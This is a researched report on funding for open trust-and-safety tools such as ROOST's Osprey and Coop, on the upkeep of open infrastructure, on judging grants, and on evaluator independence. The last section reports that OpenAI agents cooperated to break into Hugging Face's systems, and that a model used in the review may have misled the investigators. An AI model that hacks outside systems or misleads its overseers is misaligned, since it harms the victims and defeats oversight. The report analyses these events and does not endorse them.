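Discord helped fund ROOST and also gave it Osprey, its own rules engine, after months of engineering work to separate the engine from Discord's internal systems. Outside contributors then improved Osprey, and Discord now runs the improved version, so it benefited from publishing a tool that large platforms often have little reason to share. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among the founding partners, although they can use the published code without contributing, like anyone else.

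### How much of the money was cash

ROOST has given three slightly different totals for its funding. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) put the amount at more than $27 million for its first four years. François, in *Launching ROOST*, rounded it to $28 million. About three months later, ROOST reported $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions", but it did not specify in any of these announcements how much came as goods or services rather than cash.

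If all $28.5 million were cash, ROOST could spend about $7 million a year, far more than the salaries of the five staff it listed in mid-2026. ROOST was presumably saving money, paying outside engineers or counting a good deal of donated help in the total. The companies supply technical expertise as well as money, according to Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*, and a donor can value an engineer's time generously.

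A public charity's yearly tax return would answer only part of the question, because it reports gifts of property separately from cash but leaves out donated staff time. ROOST had announced no further funding round on its blog by mid-November 2026, so the original money may have to last until early 2029.

### Osprey

A platform sends Osprey a stream of events, such as logins, new accounts and posts. Osprey checks each event against rules that the platform's staff have written and sends its verdicts back to the platform's own systems, which can then remove a post or suspend an account. Rules can also attach a label to an account for later rules to use, according to a copy of Osprey's documentation hosted by Blacksky, a social network built on the same technology as Bluesky.

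Bluesky uses one such rule against accounts that advertise T-shirts. If an account is new, comes from a country on Bluesky's high-risk list and links to a known spam site, Osprey labels it a spammer. Chang says in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that the rule takes about 20 lines. Under Bluesky's old system, an analyst who spotted a new kind of spam had to ask an engineer to add a rule to the program. Analysts can now write the rules themselves.

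They can also use Osprey to investigate. An analyst who suspects an internet address can search for it and see which accounts signed in from it. Previously, the analyst had to search for a type of event, filter the results for suspicious behaviour and then look at the addresses.

### Coop

Coop organises decisions about content that people or software have flagged. A platform can set it to act automatically in clear cases and send the rest to queues for human reviewers. Managers can decide which reviewers see which queues, and Coop logs every decision. The platform runs Coop on its own servers, so its users' data doesn't have to go to ROOST.

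In the United States, platforms must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Coop can file these reports directly. According to ROOST's roadmap, more than 8 per cent of the technology industry's reports in 2024 contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence happened.

### One post from detection to report

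Suppose a new account on a small chat app posts an image of child sexual abuse that isn't in any database of known material. An app that used both tools could handle it like this:

1. The app sends Osprey events for the new account, its login and the post. A rule labels the account as suspicious because several banned accounts used the same internet address.
2. The app also sends the image to Coop. A matching program turns the image into a hash, a digital fingerprint that stays similar if somebody resizes the picture, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It finds no match.
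3. A classifier, a model that can recognise abuse in new images, gives the image a high score. Coop puts the case in the child safety queue.
4. A trained reviewer opens the case, looks at the image and the account's history, and confirms that it shows abuse.
5. Coop records the decision, tells the app to remove the post and ban the account, and sends NCMEC a report that includes the internet address.
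6. An analyst searches Osprey for that address, finds two more accounts and writes a rule to catch others like them.

Coop and Osprey still worked separately in June 2026, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. Staff at an app using both would therefore have to move information between them by hand or write code to do it. ROOST plans to let reviewers see Osprey's warnings inside Coop and send their decisions back to Osprey to improve its rules.

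The human reviewer is essential because abuse images are rare among uploads. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. On a test set of 500 abusive and 500 harmless images, nearly every flag would be correct. But if an app receives a million images and ten are abusive, the classifier will flag nine of those and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be correct, and an app that automatically banned flagged users would ban about 1,000 innocent people.

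OpenAI released a classifier for this purpose on 16 November 2026. It is free for organisations that OpenAI approves, which must have a way to review and report flagged images. Coop provides both functions, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). OpenAI's documentation states that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

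### Open safety models

ROOST also helps platforms find and use AI models that judge content. Its roadmap lists eight such models from six organisations, including OpenAI, Roblox and the French company Mistral. One of Roblox's models, for example, detects abuse in voice chat, and a model from the Canadian research institute Mila is for suicide prevention.

Several of the newer models can apply rules that a platform writes in ordinary language. PolicyLM, made by the safety company Musubi, reads a platform's policy and gives a message a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. A forum for cancer patients and a children's game could use the same model with different policies. Simple word filters can't adapt in this way. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes how AOL's profanity filter once stopped residents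 of Scunthorpe, an English town, from signing up because of four letters in the town's name.

The companies and institutes that contribute these models do most of the training. ROOST publishes guides, runs workshops and passes users' complaints back to developers. It is also planning a common format, called Pigeon, that would let a platform replace one model with another without rebuilding its systems.

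### Donated code and code that donors paid for

Each part of ROOST's collection has a different origin.

| Part | Who made it | What ROOST has done |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Discord, which donated it | Led outside contributors in preparing version 1.0 |
| Coop | The start-up Cove, whose technology ROOST bought | Rebuilt it so that others can run it, and added features |
| Hasher-Matcher-Actioner | Meta | Connected it to Coop and helps maintain it |
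| Safety models | OpenAI, Roblox, Mistral and others | Publishes guides and supports users |

Philanthropic donors paid for ROOST to acquire the technology behind Coop from Cove in July 2025, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Cove had run the software for its customers, so other organisations could not simply install it. ROOST spent several months rebuilding it, then released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June.

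Buying existing software was probably faster than building it from scratch, and it brought in an existing user: Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had been using Cove and stayed with Coop. Cove's technology also became available to more people after the sale, the reverse of what Twitter had done with Smyte. Anyone with a copy of Coop can keep running it even if ROOST closes.

### Who uses the tools

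ROOST has published detailed figures for one large and one small user.

| | Bluesky, using Osprey | Kyodo, using Coop |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 39 million users in September 2025 | Over 700 million messages in two years |
| Volume | Over 45 million events a day | About 5,600 cases in one week |
| Results | Over 100,000 enforcement actions a day | 19 reports to NCMEC in under two weeks |
| Effect on staff | 22 new rules a month, up from 13 | Separate queues for six reviewers |
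| Estimated saving | About $70,000 a year in data storage | About $390 a month compared with alternatives |

Bluesky's figures show that Osprey can handle a large social network's traffic. It processed peaks of more than 5,900 events a second, about 11 times the daily average. On average, it triggered one action for every 450 events. The figures don't show how many of those actions were correct, or whether users now see less spam.

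Kyodo's experience is a better test of ROOST's purpose, because Kyodo could not easily have built Coop itself. ROOST claims that the 19 threats to children would otherwise have gone undetected. This claim is hard to check, because Kyodo was already filing some reports by hand. Coop did make filing easier, and ROOST arranged a meeting between Kyodo and NCMEC to improve the reports.

The two savings add up to about $75,000 a year, roughly 1 per cent of what ROOST could spend annually if its funding were all cash. Those savings alone would hardly justify the grant, so most of the value must come from engineers' time, from abuse that reviewers catch, or from other users. One unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users estimates that Coop cut its safety software costs by about 95 per cent, but ROOST gives no dollar figure. Some organisations may also run the tools without telling ROOST.

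In early 2026 Discord counted more than 360 million users on platforms with open safety tools. That count apparently includes Discord's own users, whom Osprey protected before ROOST existed, so it overstates ROOST's effect. Known users of Osprey include Discord, Bluesky, and Matrix, an open messaging network.

More than 50 people have contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews to Coop. By June 2026, 437 people had bookmarked Osprey on the code-sharing site GitHub and 56 had bookmarked Coop, though people can bookmark software without using it. ROOST itself is still small, and its *Meet Our Team* page listed at least seven staff in November 2026.

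In the same month, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its register of open technology that governments and UN agencies can adopt. The alliance checks things like licensing, privacy and documentation, but does not test how much abuse Coop catches. Its approval makes Coop easier for a cautious agency to choose.

### The board and the corporate donors

ROOST's board had ten members in mid-2026, two of whom worked for corporate donors. Clint Smith of Discord co-chaired the board with Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation, and Vincent Courson worked on child safety at Google. The others included Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. ROOST has since announced three new members, including Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

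Corporate donors' employees hold a larger share of the seats on the committee that advises on technical design. In mid-2026, three of its eight members worked for Roblox, Discord or OpenAI, and the Roblox engineer was a co-chair. These three know what a large platform needs, but nobody on the committee came from a company as small as Kyodo.

ROOST's president, Camille François, says that ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization" and that foundations are among its founding partners. François adds in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* that the board will keep its work independent. Companies have two votes in ten, too few for control, but they could still have influence beyond those votes because ROOST will need new money in a few years and they can easily afford to give it.

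### Donors whose platforms create the need

Abusers use services run by Discord, Roblox and Google, and scammers can misuse OpenAI's models. A 2022 lawsuit accused Discord and Roblox of failing to stop adults from messaging children. Critics could reasonably see $27 million over four years, shared among several donors, as a cheap way to look responsible.

ROOST's tools also don't change a platform's design. They help staff respond to abuse, but the company still decides whether strangers can message a child and how many moderators to hire. ROOST's roadmap excludes tools for ordinary users. It also excludes age verification, which ROOST says other teams are already developing. This scope is convenient for the donors, but it is also sensible for a nonprofit with so few staff, and no public evidence shows that the donors imposed it.

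ROOST replies that a legal duty "doesn't write the code". It says a small group of companies files most reports to child safety hotlines while thousands of registered providers file too few or none, and that stricter laws without better tools could leave only the largest companies able to comply. This is a good argument for giving small platforms tools, but it doesn't excuse the donors from making their own services safer. A government can require them to do so while ROOST continues its work.

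Corporate money is a bigger concern when ROOST judges its donors' products. On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced independent research into the accuracy of tools that detect child abuse images. Google and OpenAI both supply such tools, and Coop connects to them. Rebecca Portnoff, who leads the research, sat on the technical committee with employees of OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. Anyone can inspect Osprey's code for favouritism, but few outsiders could repeat this research because the law restricts who may handle the images. Readers will therefore have to rely on ROOST's safeguards more than they do for its software.

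### Free software still needs skilled staff

Kyodo pays $260 a month for the servers that run Coop. That doesn't include the cost of Kyodo's six reviewers or the engineers who installed the software. The installation uses several databases on separate servers, and Kyodo's team struggled at first because the documentation was incomplete. Volunteers and ROOST staff helped the team fix errors and reduce the storage the installation needed.

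Tech Coalition's *How to build child safety capability without starting from scratch* acknowledges that many companies have no child safety specialists. Companies that use Coop still need someone to judge whether an ambiguous message is grooming and to look at disturbing images. A company with two employees and no engineer would probably get little from the free tool.

ROOST has responded by rewriting Coop's documentation and planning a simpler version that needs only one kind of database. Its roadmap also lists work on memory leaks and handling database failures, so Coop still needs more engineering than a small team would like. A company that can't run Coop itself can pay Musubi for a hosted version. The company would then have a monthly bill again, but other firms are free to offer the same service, so it would be less dependent on one supplier than Smyte's customers were.

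### Whether open code helps abusers

Osprey's code is public, so spammers can read it as easily as a platform's engineers can. Supporters of ROOST compare this with computer security, where companies once worried that open software would help hackers. According to Platformer, publishing security code mostly made people safer, because more people found flaws and more companies could afford protection.

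The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can repair a security flaw permanently, whereas a spammer who learns why a rule caught one message can write the next one differently. But ROOST can publish Osprey's code without publishing a platform's rules. A spammer can learn from the code how Osprey processes a rule, but not which websites are on Bluesky's list or how many messages an account can send before a rule catches it.

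Open models carry more risk because an abuser can download one and privately test thousands of versions of a message until one gets a low score. A platform can make this harder by writing its own policy, keeping its thresholds secret and combining the model with evidence about how an account behaves. For child abuse images, where evasion would do the most harm, OpenAI gives its classifier only to organisations it has approved, so a platform using Coop still has to apply for access even though Coop's code is open to everyone.

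## Keeping a tool running and judging whether the grant worked

Most grants for safety software pay to build it. Somebody has to keep paying for repairs, servers and staff for as long as people rely on the tool, but few donors plan for that when they make the first grant. It is also hard to tell whether a grant was worth making, because most published accounts come from funders describing their successes.

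### What a tool costs after launch

A safety tool needs engineers to fix faults and review other people's changes, someone to answer users' questions, and servers if people use it online. A test for AI models also needs new questions, because once every model passes, the test no longer distinguishes between them. A program that detects abuse needs new examples as abusers change their vocabulary.

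Security is taking up more of this work. According to AWS, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source code. A maintainer has to confirm each flaw, repair it and publish a new version. Companies whose models find the flaws are paying for some of the repairs. In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million to help maintainers handle the large number of reports, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

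Some AI safety tools keep running on very small grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists about $18,000 of "bridge funding" in 2025 for TransformerLens, a tool for examining the internals of language models. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the UK government's Inspect program, received $50,000 from three individual regrantors. Even when a government pays for the main program, donors may have to help maintain related projects.

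### A budget that runs out after 20 months

Suppose a nonprofit receives a three-year grant of $3 million for a tool that costs $2 million to build and $600,000 a year to run. The remaining $1 million pays for 20 months of running it. The yearly cost might be $360,000 for two engineers, $120,000 for user support, and $40,000 each for servers, an outside security review and new test questions. The engineers' pay is realistic for a nonprofit. The Internet Security Research Group, which runs the free web security service Let's Encrypt, paid its highest-earning engineers about $147,000 to $185,000 in 2024, before benefits, according to ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*.

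The calculation assumes that building stays within budget, running costs begin in full at launch and never rise, and the tool earns nothing. If building takes a year, the money runs out in month 32, four months before the grant is due to end. If building costs 20 per cent more than planned, the remaining money covers only 12 months of running costs instead of 20. A 10 per cent rise in running costs after the first year would shorten the 20 months by only about three weeks.

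| Remedy | What would cover $600,000 a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | $1.8 million for three more years | The donor may lose interest or money |
| Member fees | 30 members paying $20,000 each | Others can use the tool without joining |
| Paid hosting | 40 customers who each pay $24,000 and cost $9,000 to serve | Paying customers' requests come first |
| Government contract | One agency with a yearly budget | Often pays for new features, not upkeep |
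| Endowment | $15 million at a 4 per cent payout | Ties up money in a tool that may become obsolete |
| Transfer to another body | A host that can share its staff and servers | The host still needs money |

The endowment would be five times the size of the original grant. At a 3 per cent payout it would have to be $20 million, and if a $15 million fund lost a fifth of its value, the 4 per cent payout would fall from $600,000 to $480,000. Spending the $15 million directly would keep the tool running for 25 years, even without investment income. Few tests of AI models will be useful for that long, so a donor who wants to give the nonprofit some security could instead set aside $3 million to cover five years. An endowment makes more sense for an incident database, because old records stay useful.

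Fundraising also costs money. ISRG spent 12.3 per cent of its budget on it in the first ten months of 2025, according to ISRG (2025), and four of its 25 staff work on fundraising. At that rate, the nonprofit would have to raise about $684,000 a year to have $600,000 for the tool. It should also start fundraising well before the money runs out, because funders can take months to decide.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

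OpenSSL is a free software library that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. In April 2014 its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. The foundation that raised money for OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, and OpenSSL had more than half a million lines of code.

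OpenSSL also earned money from consulting. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, wrote in an essay reproduced by Zeus News that the foundation charged $250 an hour and had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Only one developer had no other job. Almost all of the contracts paid for specific features, and almost none paid for upkeep such as reviewing code or preparing new versions.

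Publicity about Heartbleed brought in about 200 donations in a week, totaling roughly $9,000. Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers. Even they might not have caught the flaw, which large companies with their own security teams missed during the two years it sat in public code.

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, then set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative with money from technology companies. The fund paid two of OpenSSL's main developers and made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. Its successors, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Alpha-Omega, support a much wider range of software. OpenSSF awarded $663,000 to technical projects in 2025 (OpenSSF, 2025), an average of about $21,000 for each of its 32 projects. The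 $12.5 million that OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega received in 2026 is therefore a large increase.

Two organisations now support OpenSSL. The OpenSSL Corporation earned all of its 2025 revenue from support contracts and nearly broke even that year (OpenSSL Corporation, 2026). The OpenSSL Foundation, which relies on sponsors and donors, published its first annual report in December 2024, more than ten years after Heartbleed, and described it as a renewed commitment to transparency (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). In August 2025 the nonprofit SPI invited OpenSSL to join the projects for which it collects and holds donations (SPI, 2025).

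Employees of the two organisations made 62.5 per cent of the changes to OpenSSL's code in early 2026 and did 78 per cent of the reviews, according to OpenSSL (2026). Individuals outside any company made a quarter of the changes but did only 3 per cent of the reviews. Far fewer people will review other people's code unpaid than will write code that interests them.

Support contracts can fund a safety tool only if its users would lose money when it failed. A company could sell support for moderation software on that basis, but an incident database can fall a month out of date without taking down anyone's website.

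### Let's Encrypt's many sponsors

Let's Encrypt issues free digital certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the right website and encrypt the connection. It served 762 million websites in 2025, up from 492 million a year earlier. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, spent $7.9 million on all its projects in 2024. If about half of that goes to Let's Encrypt, as it did in 2025, the service costs about half a cent per website per year.

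In 2025 ISRG got 40 per cent of its income from sponsorships, 24 per cent from grants and 23 per cent from other contributions. It had 94 sponsors and funders in 2020, according to ISRG (2020). Web hosts and technology companies have a strong reason to sponsor it because their customers need certificates. With that many sponsors, ISRG would only have to cut its budget a little if it lost one, whereas a tool with a single donor would have to close if that donor left.

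ISRG still had a bad year in 2023, when its revenue fell from $8.1 million to $5.2 million and its spending rose to $7.8 million. Part of the fall may be an accounting effect, because charities often record a multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it. But ISRG's net assets shrank to $3.4 million, enough for about five months of spending. Revenue recovered to $9.6 million in 2024, and net assets grew to nearly eight months' spending. The invented tool would need about $400,000 in reserve for the same protection, and a donor who pays only for listed expenses would not let it save that much.

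Governments have also helped, mostly by funding specific improvements. According to ISRG, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency gave €1 million to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers, and an earlier $1.5 million from the German Sovereign Tech Fund paid for work on programs including a video decoder and software that looks up internet addresses. This money is welcome, but like OpenSSL's old contracts, it doesn't cover the ordinary work, which someone else has to pay for.

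Success can also make fundraising harder. David Nalley, an ISRG director who works at Amazon, said in 2020 that people now expect encryption to be easy, so they pay less attention to how it works. A safety tool that prevents problems without people noticing would have the same difficulty.

### What Google's closure of Perspective costs

Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The *New York Times* and other publishers used it, and it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to check their models' replies and remove harmful text from training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

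Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has improved, and to Jigsaw's interest in new problems. Jigsaw offers users no direct help in moving to an alternative.

The first reason is fair for many forums. On the support site of the forum software Discourse, users who noticed the closure soon turned to general language models instead. Researchers will lose more. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and after December nobody will be able to check their scores by rerunning the service.

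Comparing results was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. Free access had let researchers across the field depend on a tool that Jigsaw could change or withdraw.

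Jigsaw could cheaply reduce the damage by publishing the old models and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled the training data, as Hartmann and colleagues ask. Hartmann's team has saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare future tools with it. Meta set a better example in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons. A donor can prepare for closure in the first grant agreement by requiring published code and numbered versions, and by setting aside a few months' funding for a handover.

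Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to fund any successor, so that losing one would only slow the work. They acknowledge that no lasting way to fund it exists yet, and they don't estimate its cost. ISRG comes close to their ideal, but its sponsors sell services that depend on certificates. No industry depends on research into online abuse in the same way, so a replacement for Perspective will probably need funding from universities, governments or foundations.

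### Four measures of success

How widely a tool is used is the easiest measure of its success to collect, and often the least informative. Jigsaw's Perspective was widely used, and its popularity encouraged people to use it for things it measured badly. When researchers compared its scores with people's judgements of incivility in tweets from members of Congress, a task Jigsaw had not designed it for, the best result was 0.33 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

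A funder learns more by asking users which decision they would have made differently without the tool. The answer should name a particular product change, rule or investigation, since most users of a free tool will politely say it helped. For example, Google's new manipulation tests, which followed FAR.AI's findings about Gemini, are stronger evidence for that grant than any number of downloads.

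The number of problems a tool finds is useful for judging a grant if the funder also counts false alarms and repairs. A list of 500 software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders until somebody fixes them. A tool that finds nothing is harder to judge, because the models it tested may be safe or the tool may be poor. Its makers can check by planting known faults and seeing how many it catches.

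The fourth measure is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the grant. Suppose a detection tool saves its users $100,000 a month, or $3.6 million over three years. Without the grant, there was a 70 per cent chance that another donor would have funded the tool six months later and a 30 per cent chance that nobody would have. The grant deserves credit for only $600,000 in the first case and all $3.6 million in the second, for a weighted average of $1.5 million. The donor can't know the 70 per cent exactly, but writing down an estimate before making the grant prevents the donor from choosing a more flattering one later.

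### What funders' own accounts show

Manifund has published a retrospective on its regranting programme, one of the few on small AI safety grants. In July 2023 two regrantors gave Neuronpedia $2,500, its first funding. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its interpretability tools. That October another regrantor gave Rob Long, who researches AI consciousness, $7,200 for five weeks of work. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare.

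The evidence that the grant made a difference is stronger for Long than for Neuronpedia, because without the money he would have been applying for jobs instead of doing research. He called the grant "absolutely clutch", though as a grateful recipient he is not neutral. Neuronpedia's first $2,500 may have done a lot for its founder's morale, but at least four other funders supported the project later. If all five claim the whole tool as their own success, it will be counted five times in the field's record.

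Manifund's largest claim concerns Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 from its regrantors in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Based on Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, Manifund calculates that its stake would have grown 53 times, to $7.6 million, which is more than it has spent on all its regrants. But the calculation treats one donor's decision as a market price. Coefficient's grant funds research that Resolution has yet to do, so it shows that Timaeus impressed a bigger funder but doesn't yet show whether AI is safer.

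Manifund was raising money for more regranting when it published these cases, and it used an AI program to help pick the best ones. The six successes it describes received about $741,000. By mid-2026 its regrantors had made 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, to 201 projects. A few large successes can in principle justify the whole programme, as Manifund argues, but the donor still needs to know how much the successes were worth and whether they would have happened without the grants.

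Judging a grant programme only by the projects that did well is survivorship bias. Suppose each of the 201 projects had a 3 per cent chance of becoming prominent with or without the grant. About six would become prominent anyway, and the funder could truthfully describe six impressive projects even though the grants had achieved nothing. Manifund's regrantors probably did better than that, because some recipients had few other options, but a list of successes can't show it.

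A broader record, a table of 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, avoids some of this selection. It compares grants with the number of papers in each research area. Its compiler concluded that funding and research attention usually come years apart. Papers on interpretability, for example, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the table contains only about $1 million of grants for that work. In governance, funding came before research attention.

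Some of the mismatch comes from missing records. The table has no grants for evaluations before 2024, yet Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 to the evaluator Apollo Research in 2023, after other funders had given it $2 million. AI companies also pay for much interpretability research. Even a real mismatch would not mean the grants failed, since donors may be right to fund an area before it becomes popular or to leave a popular one to others.

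The delay is a good reason to wait before judging grants. Neuronpedia began as a game, and a funder who assessed it after a few months would not have seen the research tools that made it useful. Of Manifund's 331 regrants, 146 date from April 2025 or later, so many are too recent to judge.

### A fairer test

A fair test would follow everyone who applied, including those who were rejected. The funder would choose its measures before seeing any results, and an independent evaluator would check both groups on the same date. Public records, such as released software and published papers, would cover rejected applicants who don't want to fill in a funder's survey.

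Grantmaking.ai's trial round funded 33 projects and left 58 others with a reviewer's endorsement but no money, so the two groups can be compared. Suppose that after two years 10 of the funded projects (30 per cent) and 9 of the others (16 per cent) were still producing useful work. That would be weak evidence that the grants worked, because with so few projects a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the grants had no effect. The funded projects may also have been better from the start, which is presumably why they got the money.

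Some of the unfunded projects will have found another donor. A researcher should record this and keep those projects in the comparison, because they show how often the money would have come from elsewhere. Dropping them would make the grants look more necessary than they were.

Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones is misleading when the better applicants get the money. A funder could solve this by randomly funding half of the applications it rates about equally and following both halves. BlueDot Impact is well placed to do this because it makes many small grants. The method wouldn't work for a grant like Resolution's because there is no similar group of applicants to compare it with.

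## Keeping evaluators independent of those who pay

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents cooperated to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. The investigators took no fee, but OpenAI decided much of what they could look at and could remove non-public information from what they published.

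### The investigation at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist and on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI, studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

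Donors made the rest possible. They provide almost all of METR's funding, and one donor, Coefficient Giving, gave Redwood a $36.6 million grant. According to TNW, the grant was for research on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. It is worth about 90 times as much as the credits, but Coefficient did not commission this investigation.

In late July, METR had said that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI supplied most of the relevant transcripts and let its staff talk to the investigators. It did not let the investigators run the main model, which it said it had also closed to its own researchers. The investigation did not cover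 how the behaviour arose in training.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators could not examine what agents did to OpenAI's own systems in the week after. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start of the period as 7 July, when nearly all the transcripts begin.

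OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that they noted any other redaction important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

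They admit in a footnote that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A list of donors would not have revealed this pressure.

Readers who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* disagreed about how useful the arrangement was. One objected that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. Another replied that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved incomplete. A third praised the investigators' work but thought it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could refuse them access to the next incident. This reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, granted by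 law if necessary.

The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI strongly influenced which questions they asked. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in those days, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about how well OpenAI handled the incident.

### Fees, free access and jobs

A company can pay its evaluator directly. Apollo Research, which charges for its work, argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as in more established industries. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires many companies to have an audit and bars auditors with close ties to the client. An AI company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can often hire a different evaluator or go without one.

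How much a payment matters depends on the work. Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations but also takes some from large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. That is a small problem for an estimate of how many chips Google owns, which other researchers can check against public data, but it would be a bigger problem for a judgement about whether Google's models are safe.

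Evaluators can also come to depend on free access, which is harder to replace than money. If OpenAI stopped giving METR credits, a donor could cover the $400,000 but could not supply transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

The credits created another problem at OpenAI because they paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied on Sol to analyse most of it. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Donated money could have paid for a rival's model instead, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential records.

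An evaluator's staff may also hope to work one day for the company they evaluate. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, describes "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies as an obstacle to hiring at METR, which Barnes founded. A researcher who might apply to Anthropic in two years has a reason not to make enemies there, whoever pays their salary now.

Friendships can have the same effect. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. An evaluator could keep staff from assessing their friends' companies and ask them not to join a company for a year after assessing it. The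 waiting period would deter some recruits in a field that already has few experts.

Gifts from a company's employees are the newest concern, because Anthropic's staff have pledged shares worth tens of billions of dollars to charity. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, if they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. It can enforce this only when it knows where a gift comes from, and a donor-advised fund can pass on money without naming the donor.

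### A donor with shares in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic, and a nonprofit now holds their stake. Critics of the foundation value the stake at more than $7 billion. Shares worth $7 billion would be just under 0.5 per cent of Anthropic at its listing value, and about equal to the total that Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014, by TNW's figure. The critics' number is best treated as an estimate. A US private foundation has to list its investments in its public tax return, so if the nonprofit is one, readers can check the number against its return.

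The critics argue that evaluators who depend on Moskovitz and Tuna's money cannot judge Anthropic freely. If a damaging report lowered Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent, a $7 billion stake would lose $700 million, more than all the donors in Manifund's table gave to AI safety in 2025. An evaluator aware of this might soften a conclusion or examine another company instead, even if nobody at Coefficient asked for leniency.

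The Anthropic shares belong to a nonprofit, so Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend the gains on themselves. That removes greed as a motive, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if the shares rise. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook shares, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic's success. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," but his denial adds no evidence.

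Donors who fund evaluators because they fear a catastrophe have a reason to want accurate evaluations, since an evaluator that misses the danger is useless to them. But a donor who owns shares in Anthropic may sincerely believe that AI will be safer if the company beats its rivals. Such a donor would see no conflict between the shares and the mission, and might not notice a bias towards the company.

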